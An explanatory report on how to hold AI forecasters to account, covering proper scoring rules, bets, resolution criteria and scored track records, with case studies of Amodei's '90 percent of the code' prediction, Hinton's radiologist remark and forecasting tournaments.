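# Holding AI forecasters to account: track records, bets, and predictions without a date

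## Forecasts, scores and odds: what the reader needs to know

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as AI that matches or outperforms people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Other authors use different thresholds. A person's AI timeline is their view of when AI will reach such a threshold.

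These views are hard to check mainly because a prediction draws attention when it is made, while any error shows months or years later, when few people look. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website with no named author, still listed this as one of four misses among the five predictions it counted as settled. The error in a dismissal can also take time to show. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted great progress by AI in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

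The people who make such predictions have something to gain from them. Company leaders need money and staff, and Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts drive funding, attract talent and signal urgency to regulators, so a forecast may speed up what it describes. Researchers who warn of danger can gain influence with governments. In 2023 the UN Secretary General responded to a public statement on extinction risk from AI in less than two weeks. Commentators depend on attracting readers, as do many sceptics, who can also earn a reputation for sobriety at little risk if it takes ten years to prove them wrong.

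Each camp is quick to question the other's motives. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) collects examples. The investor Marc Andreessen describes some of those who warn about AI as executives who would profit if regulation kept competitors out. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace enthusiasm for AI to a political ideology. Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said his own worry came from being "mildly depressed". A forecaster's motive is a reason to check the forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

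### Claim, forecast, scenario and goal

Four different kinds of statement pass for predictions, and a fair judge has to treat each differently.

A claim asserts that something will happen, or never will, without a date or a probability. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which machines would transform human life, was inevitable. Fisher and Severini quote him as writing that the process that would bring it about "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important". No event in any particular year could count against his claim. The same is true of the statement that machines will never really think. Many public predictions give a date but no probability. One example, as the AI Forecast Ledger lists it, is Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader can mark it as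 a miss but cannot tell how sure Musk was.

In this report, a forecast has an event, a date and a probability. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that each carry a million-dollar prize, by December 2027. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, though formal validation could take several years. Todd already calls the estimate "woefully off", and anyone can calculate how far off it was if the solution holds up.

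A scenario tells one possible story in detail. The best-known in this field is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 and which describes a very fast run to AGI and beyond. Todd notes that it shows its authors' modal forecast, which is earlier than their median. Someone might give an event a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over later years and "never". The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, but the event only becomes more likely than not by 2030 (the median). If that person wrote a story set in 2027, they would still think the event had only a 20% chance of arriving that year. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use scenarios as defence planners do, to prepare for plausible events that would matter a great deal even if the chance is low.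 It would be unfair to grade a scenario as if every event in it were a promise, but its numbers can be checked. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion.

A goal states what someone is trying to achieve. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company thought it "plausible" that it would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had declared the first target met. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman repeated the news on stage at the end of the month. This differs from a forecast that came true on time, although it resembles one. "Plausible"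 could mean 30% or 80%, and a company may sensibly pursue a target it expects to miss. OpenAI also set the target, worked towards it and announced the result itself.

The case also shows why wording matters. Ammon News' reprint (2026) of Chen's article gives OpenAI's description of the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A sceptic might have asked for more, such as the ability to detect a badly posed task. To settle the matter, the two sides would have needed resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. Good criteria specify the event, the deadline, and who or what will judge.

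A forum review of dated predictions, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes one that was easy to score and one that was harder. One user predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, by the end of 2025. The reviewer marked this false because the high score was 37.2%. The other prediction was of a serious AI incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. The reviewer marked it only "likely false", having seen no strong sign of such an incident. The prediction didn't specify who would decide whether AI had caused a given loss.

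Small changes in wording can move a timeline by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Even when the definition stayed the same, the question's framing shifted answers by 10 to 15 years.

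### Calibration and the two common scores

One way to judge forecasters is by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a single miss proves little. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent events will still see at least one of them fail to happen about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

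A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If half the events on a list come true, someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely. Someone who correctly separates the same events into those with a 90% chance and those with a 10% chance is just as well calibrated and far more useful. A score has to reflect that difference as well as calibration.

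The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In the example just given, the person who always says 50% scores 0.25 and the one who sorts the events can expect 0.09. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for complete confidence in the right outcome and negative otherwise, so closer to zero is better. Many statisticians flip the sign and treat it as a penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

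If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The log score is ln 0.1 = −2.30, because the forecaster gave a 10% chance to what actually happened. A forecaster who said 60% would get a Brier score of 0.36 and a log score of ln 0.4 = −0.92.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
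|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

As the bottom row shows, a forecast made with total certainty that proves wrong gets a penalty of 1 on the Brier score but an infinite penalty on the log score, which no later success can offset. If the Millennium Prize solution stands, Todd's 7% forecast will get 0.86 on the Brier score and −2.66 on the log score, a little worse than the 90% forecast that failed.

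Published Brier scores come in two versions. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives the formula that adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score from the version that counts only one answer, so 0.81 becomes 1.62.

### Why these scores reward honesty

Glenn Brier, who proposed the score in 1950, wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Some rules that sound fair fail this test. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a friend, Skylar, who knows about the weather, for an honest forecast. One obvious scheme pays her an amount equal to the probability she gave to whatever happened. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 60%. If she says 60%, her average payment is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she says 100%, it is 0.6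 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, so she earns more by exaggerating. Public attention probably rewards exaggeration too, since a confident prediction brings fame if it comes true and is soon forgotten if it fails.

The Brier score gives a different result. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term depends only on the belief. The first is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to state one's true belief, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) also proves. Skylar, who believes 60%, has an expected score of 0.24 if she says so and a worse one, 0.33, if she claims 90%. Honesty is also best under the log score, where she would average −0.67 by saying 60% and −0.98 by claiming 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when,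 as with these two, the honest answer is the only one that gives the best expected score.

A plain count of hits and misses fails this test. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a count registers only whether a forecast is above or below a threshold, usually 50%. Someone who says 51% gets the same mark as someone who says 99%, so neither has any reason to be exact.

The choice between proper scores still matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel warn, two of them can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and one forecaster gave all ten 99% while another gave all ten 70%. The first does better on the Brier score (0.098 against 0.13, where lower is better), but the second does better on the log score (−0.44 against −0.47, where higher is better), because the log score heavily penalizes the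 one failure at 99%. Anyone who scores AI forecasters should therefore choose the scoring rule before looking at the results.

### Odds and the break-even probability

A bet also puts a number on a belief, though a rougher one. Suppose one person stakes $10,000 to win $40,000 if an event happens, which is a bet at odds of 4 to 1. Their break-even probability, at which the expected profit is zero, is their own stake divided by the sum of both stakes (10,000 / 50,000, or 20%). The person on the other side stakes $40,000 to win $10,000, so they need an 80% chance of being right to break even. Both expect to profit only if the first person puts the probability of the event above 20% and the second puts it below.

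Accepting the bet shows little more than that the person thinks the event is over 20% likely. Someone who believes it has a 25% chance expects to make $2,500, and someone who believes 90% expects $35,000, so both should accept. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets in this way*, notes that bets and probabilities can be converted into each other in theory, but that betting is complicated in practice. For example, the loser may not pay, and people differ in how much risk they can bear. A large profit doesn't prove good judgement either. *Foresight Arena* notes that traders can raise their profits by betting heavily on near-certain events, whatever the quality of their predictions.

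### The tools, and the premise to test

Three tools can hold a forecaster to account. A scored record collects the forecasts of a person or publication and grades them against what happened. The annual State of AI Report does this with its own forecasts, and of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. A bet commits two people who disagree to a payment that depends on who is right. *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013), from the Long Now Foundation, describes the site Long Bets, where a public prediction becomes a bet when someone challenges it, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. A contract on a prediction market pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and since anyone on the market can trade it, its price gives a rough probability of the event.

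Of these, the bet carries the most moral weight in arguments about AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner have urged pundits to bet on their predictions, though they grant that it is hard to design well-defined bets that still capture a complex question (*Better Learning Through Betting*, 2016). The economist Bryan Caplan goes much further, calling intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards" (*The most profound way I changed my mind*, Econlib, 2016).

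That charge assumes that people who make bold claims rarely accept bets on them. The assumption should be tested on everyone it might cover, since someone who says that AI will never match human beings has made as bold a claim as someone who expects it to do so next year. Nobody is known to have measured how often either kind of forecaster accepts bets. A proper count would need the offers that people received, the terms of each and the replies. It would also need the same figures for cautious forecasters, to show whether people who make bold claims accept less often.

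## Turning a public statement into a forecast that can be scored

Most public statements about AI lack at least one part that a score needs. The speaker leaves out the probability, or whom the statement covers, or what would count as success, and whoever grades it has to fill the gap. Two honest graders can fill it differently and reach opposite verdicts. A fixed procedure can't remove that discretion, but it lets readers see where the grader used it:

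1. Find the original wording, the question the speaker was answering, and what came just before and after.
2. Identify the event, the population it covers, the deadline and the stated confidence. If one is missing, note that it is missing.
3. List the readings that a reasonable listener could have taken away.
4. Fix the criteria and the source of evidence for each reading before looking at the outcome.
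5. Record a verdict for each reading and publish them all.

A prediction about computer code by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is a good test case because it is short and famous, and people still disagree about whether it came true.

### What Amodei said

Amodei made the prediction on 10 March 2025 in a public interview, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked what AI would do to jobs, he said programming was one of the areas of fastest progress. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to specify what an application should do, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

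The latest deadline for the 90% is therefore 10 September 2025. Amodei didn't specify the population, since "the code" could mean the world's or Anthropic's. He also didn't specify the unit, and 90% of the lines is not the same as 90% of the useful work. His only indication of confidence was "I think". He did say "70 or 80 percent" earlier that evening, but he was talking about AI that would match Nobel Prize winners within two to four years, so a grader can't use that figure as his confidence in the code prediction.

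A grader can try to infer the confidence from the range. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the middle of the range, 4.5 months, as Amodei's median and suggested that he had given the event about a 65% chance of happening within six months. A miss at 65% earns a Brier score of 0.42 and a log score of −1.05. But "three to six months" could also be a range that Amodei was 80% sure of, with a 10% chance on each side. He would then have given the event a 90% chance of happening within six months, and the same miss would score 0.81 and −2.30, nearly doubling the Brier penalty. Since Amodei gave no probability and the score depends so much on the grader's guess, it is safer to record only whether the event happened on time.

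### The verdicts in 2025

If "the code" means all the code that anyone writes, the prediction failed badly. After the six months were up, The Information, a technology news outlet, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for the exact figures, but both are so far below 90% that better data would hardly have changed the verdict.

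Redwood Research chose what it called the charitable interpretation, that Amodei was talking about Anthropic itself. A little over seven months after the prediction, it estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic's staff, that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged into code that other employees might use or the company might release. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. AI's share of all code that was of any use, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though this was hard to measure. Redwood Research concluded that the prediction was probably false, because people don't usually count throwaway scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer writes.

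Amodei disagreed, at least at first. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He later told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei answered that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Later coverage repeated the claim more widely than the qualification, under headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

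Some graders reject lines of code as a measure altogether. *2025 in AI predictions* marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and said that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. If the prediction is read as a claim about useful work, it needs a different measure. A rough one is output per engineer. If engineers work the same hours and AI does 90% of the work, each engineer should get about ten times as much done. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI really wrote 90% of the lines, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. By this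 measure, the prediction was false at its deadline and still some way from coming true six months later.

### What came true late

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026). That is evidence about one unusually keen user. Anthropic later reported that, by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged across the company, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

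Then, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported the filing's figure that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That was eighteen months after the prediction, so on this reading it came true about a year late. Redwood Research had expected the wait to be nine to fifteen months, which was probably a little early as well, since the company still described the share as "more than 80%" in the fourteenth month.

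The filing doesn't quite settle the question. Montoro points out that Anthropic did not state how much of Claude's code goes into production without human corrections, or define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of changes. The definition could matter when comparing the company's figures. Anthropic had earlier reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that an amended version of the filing put the average code contributed per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have risen sharply in one quarter, but the two documents may also have counted different things.

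| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | At the deadline, September 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| All code, worldwide | Failed, at roughly 40% | Unknown |
| Lines merged across Anthropic | Failed, at roughly 50% | Probably true by September 2026, about a year late |
| Lines merged on some Anthropic teams | Probably true | True |
| All useful code at Anthropic, with throwaway scripts | Unclear, nearer 90% than 50% | Probably true |
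| Useful work at Anthropic | Failed | Still false in March 2026 |

A grader can use real figures to embarrass Amodei by counting all the world's code, or to defend him by counting only the best teams' code. The broad reading is more plausible, because Amodei was answering a question about employment in general and a little later spoke of AI taking over the remaining human tasks "in every industry". "The code" would also be a strange way to refer to the output of a few teams. The fairest short verdict is that the prediction missed its deadline on every natural reading and came true at Anthropic about a year late. The AI Forecast Ledger records only a miss, which is correct but leaves out the later result at Anthropic. That result matters because a manager in March 2025 would have been wrong to plan for that autumn on Amodei's word, but also wrong to dismiss the idea for the rest of the decade.

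### Hinton and the radiologists

A grader can score a forecast against a different event from the one predicted. The AI Forecast Ledger lists Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark under "Radiologists obsolete" and counts it as a miss because radiologists' jobs did not disappear. In the quotation on the same page, Hinton advises that "People should stop training radiologists now" and predicts how well AI will perform, without giving a number of jobs. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would "do better than radiologists".

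The evidence clearly shows that employment grew. The ledger cites a count by the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, in which the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. It also cites a 2025 article that describes a significant shortage of radiologists. The count starts two years before the remark and ends two years after the deadline, so it doesn't match the forecast period exactly, but nothing in it suggests a collapse in between.

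The performance forecast is harder to grade because Hinton didn't specify what AI would do better, though he did give a deadline of 2021. A system might beat radiologists at spotting one disease on one kind of scan but be unable to do the rest of the job, which includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. The forecast failed if it meant the whole job, but if it meant single tasks, the verdict would depend on which ones the grader picked.

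People can judge Hinton's advice by its results, even though it is not a forecast. In the United States, a doctor who began specialist training in radiology in 2016 would have finished around 2021 and entered a profession short of staff. If hospitals had followed the advice, the shortage would have been worse. That is a good reason to call the remark a mistake, and a better one than the claim that Hinton predicted a fall in headcount.

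### "May", "could" and "probably"

Amodei's second sentence is harder to score than his first because he said only that in twelve months we "may" be in a world where AI writes essentially all of the code. Redwood Research notes that people often misquote this as something he expected. If he had said "will", the prediction would have failed even at Anthropic, where AI's share of the code was only somewhere above 80% two months after the deadline. "May" fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 60%, and the event's failure to occur doesn't contradict it.

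Sceptics use the same kind of language. In 2025 Gary Marcus predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four tasks on a list by the end of the year, and *2025 in AI predictions* marked this correct. Marcus also said he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none of them. Only the first statement could have turned out wrong, because the second only reports how he would feel.

Words that sound more definite still cover a wide range of probabilities. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

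"Probably" and "likely" imply more than 50%, so a grader can mark the direction right or wrong. Scoring the confidence requires a number, which takes only a few more characters to write. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes one user who thought it "likely (p=.6)" that a particular family of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the prediction's Brier score is 0.36. Elon Musk gave only the word "probably" for his missed prediction about 2025, so its score would be 0.30 if he meant 55% and 0.90 if he meant 95%.

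The best way to make a vague forecast scorable is to ask the speaker for a probability before the deadline. If the speaker doesn't answer, a grader can publish a conversion table in advance that, for instance, counts "probably" as 70%, and apply it to everyone. The scores will then be comparable, but they will partly depend on the table. Picking a number for each speaker after the event would be wrong.

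### "AGI", and tests that miss the point

A date and a probability are of little use if the event has no definition. Sam Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably" arrive during the current US president's term. Others have used the term to mean very different things. The programmer Victor Taelin meant an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, as well as he could. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, meant AI that could replace people more cheaply in most human jobs, weighted by how much power the jobs carry. AI could pass Taelin's test years before it passed Critch's. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that one or more companies would *claim* to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, which avoids part of the problem because a grader can check press releases for such a claim.

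The dispute over Metaculus's AGI questions shows that precise criteria bring a different problem. One of the best-known questions is when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced. To qualify, a single system has to pass for human in a typed conversation, in a contest like the former Loebner Prize. It has to score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns and do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam. It also has to learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within 100 hours of play.

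One complaint about Metaculus's "weakly general" AI question is that its four tests are too easy. A system could pass them all and still be unable to do an ordinary office job, so it is misleading to quote the question's date as a forecast of AGI. The opposite complaint is that a very capable system could fail on a technicality. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more. Another condition refers to the Loebner Prize, which has not run since 2019. A stricter Metaculus question requires, among other things, that the system can assemble a model car, so an AI that could do every desk job would fail if it couldn't control a robot. In August 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger still listed the "weakly general" question as pending.

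Both complaints are fair, but judges can't fully satisfy both. If they apply the written criteria literally, forecasters have to predict whether anyone will bother to run a test on an old video game, and if they go by what the criteria were meant to measure, forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions. People who have staked points or money on the written criteria are entitled to the literal result. Someone who wants to know whether AGI has arrived also needs a separate judgment about whether the criteria still measure it.

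Amodei's 90% has the same weakness. A study reported by Ars Technica and summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (October 2026) found that coding agents increase the amount of code but not the amount of finished software, because people can't review the code fast enough. A company could therefore reach 90%, or 99%, without shipping more products.

### Graders who know the result

Under the procedure, graders are supposed to fix the criteria before they look at the outcome, but this is usually impossible for famous predictions. Anyone who lists the readings of Amodei's sentence today already knows roughly how each one turned out, and it is hard to judge how natural a reading is without thinking about whom it helps. Hinton's remark entered the ledger in June 2026, about five years after the deadline, when the growth in the number of radiologists was already public.

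Graders often have a stake as well. Amodei was grading himself when he called his prediction "absolutely true". The Redwood Research author had expected the prediction to fail, and estimated that this view had earned "a little over 1 bit" of credit against Amodei's, meaning that what happened was slightly more than twice as probable under that view as under Amodei's. The author disclosed this expectation and gave a separate estimate for each way of counting, so readers who disagree about the right measure can still use the figures.

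The AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts blind, and it reports that they agreed with its verdict on Hinton. This can catch a careless or biased reading of the evidence, but it does little about a badly chosen criterion if the checkers apply the same one. Both models could agree that the number of radiologists rose without checking whether Hinton had predicted a fall. A better check would be to give the original transcript, without the later evidence, to someone who doesn't know the outcome and have them list and rank the possible meanings of the prediction. For new predictions, a simpler solution is to write the criteria in the week the prediction appears and send them to the speaker for correction.

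### When the verdict is "cannot be scored"

Vague wording alone doesn't make a statement impossible to score. If every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict, the grader should record that verdict. Musk's "smarter than any single human" is vague, but AI at the end of 2025 failed to meet it on any reading that covers the full range of human abilities. "Cannot be scored" is the right verdict in three situations:

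- The words fit every outcome, as with "may", "could" and "wouldn't be shocked".
- Equally natural readings lead to opposite verdicts, and the speaker hasn't said which one was meant.
- The evidence that would decide the matter doesn't exist or isn't public.

The third can change. Amodei's prediction as it applied to Anthropic was nearly unscorable for outsiders in September 2025, but it became much easier to grade once the company published its figures. A grader should therefore give the reason for the verdict and reopen the case if new evidence appears. "Pending", by contrast, means that the deadline has not yet passed.

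Many graders have no category for statements too vague to score. The AI Forecast Ledger sorts predictions into hit, missed, on track and pending, so it must either force a vague statement into one of these categories or leave it out. Leaving it out makes vague speakers look better. Suppose one commentator makes twenty predictions, of which sixteen are too vague to score and three of the other four come true. A second commentator makes twenty clear predictions, and thirteen come true. If the grader leaves out the vague ones, the first commentator has a success rate of 75% and the second 65%, although the second told the public far more. If the grader publishes all the counts, readers can see that only four of the first commentator's twenty predictions could be checked.

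Counting these statements as misses would be wrong too, since the speaker may have been right. It would also push graders to stretch the wording until they could score it. Counting them separately avoids both errors and gives speakers a reason to be clear. Redwood Research worried that its own criticism of Amodei might discourage company leaders from making specific predictions. That risk is real as long as a precise forecast that fails hurts its author more than a vague one that nobody can grade. A friendly grader could also use the separate category to rescue a failed prediction. Graders should therefore decide whether a statement is too vague when they set the criteria, before anyone checks what happened.

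## Compiling a track record, and what the scored records show

A track record needs many predictions, not just one like Amodei's about code. How the grader collects them can decide the result before the scoring begins.

### What goes into the record

The grader should set a sampling rule before recording any predictions, such as "every dated prediction about AI in this person's published interviews in 2025" or "everyone's answers to these forty questions". Without a rule, graders will mostly record the predictions they remember, which are the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong. The AI Forecast Ledger openly collects the "loudest" predictions, which is reasonable for a site about hype, but its success rate doesn't measure how good AI forecasters are in general.

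A good rule also includes dull forecasts. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that rivals would not make a "meaningful dent" in the market position of the chipmaker Nvidia, and they didn't. A year later it predicted that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch, and none did. Both predictions are on the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a page that lists all its past forecasts. Quoting only one of them could make the forecasters look wise or foolish.

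Some outcomes are easy to predict, so a forecaster's success rate means little without a baseline to compare it with. Someone who predicts every January that Switzerland won't go to war will have an excellent record without showing any skill. The usual baselines are that nothing will change and that the recent trend will continue. Anyone can make either forecast, so an expert ought to beat both.

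The scoring date can also distort the record. A prediction that AI will do something by the end of 2026 can come true in March, but it can't fail until the year is over. A grader who scores only the settled predictions in August will therefore overstate the success rate. It is safer to wait for the deadline and then score every prediction that was due, and to report how many are still open in the meantime.

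### How small numbers mislead

Someone who flips a coin to answer ten yes-or-no questions has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right (176 of the 1,024 possible sequences). If a hundred people do this, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one gets nine or ten right, and that person will look like a highly skilled forecaster. Luck matters much less over a hundred questions, where a coin-flipper has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting 70 or more right.

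The AI Forecast Ledger's record of one success in five is too small to establish much. Even if the five had been a random sample, which they were not, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from under 1% to 72%.

Forecasts about AI also tend to be right or wrong together. If a new training method raises scores in mathematics, programming and science at once, a forecaster who didn't expect it will be wrong about all three for the same reason. Ten such forecasts may carry little more information than two or three, so a record that covers several subjects and years is better evidence of a forecaster's skill than a longer one about a single year's test scores.

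### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

A tournament avoids selective memory because everyone answers the same questions. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran one about threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and experts in subjects such as AI and climate change. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument.

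The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which came out in September 2025, scores the 38 questions (of 172) that had settled by the middle of that year. Four of them concerned AI's results on well-known tests. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, where AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the results, gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

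| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. On the olympiad question, their log score was −3.77, against −2.45 for the experts.

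Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The two groups may have come out level because the superforecasters did better on climate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The superforecasters' poor record on AI tests therefore doesn't mean that they forecast poorly overall.

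The participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical superforecaster or expert didn't beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule.

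Earlier forecasts had also underestimated AI progress on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to predict AI performance on MATH, MMLU and two other tests. Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting* (2023) that the first year's results lay in the far upper tail of what the forecasters had thought possible. Steinhardt then made forecasts too, and according to Sarma and colleagues, these and the Metaculus crowd's turned out to be the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. The funder Open Philanthropy analyzed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on such tests.

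Expert forecasts of AI progress have not always been too slow, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years after the survey, it concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". The milestones included practical tasks, such as folding laundry, and tasks that language models do well, such as writing school essays.

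### A survey of people who expected a lot

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the group behind *AI 2027* to analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and they were far from typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

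| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
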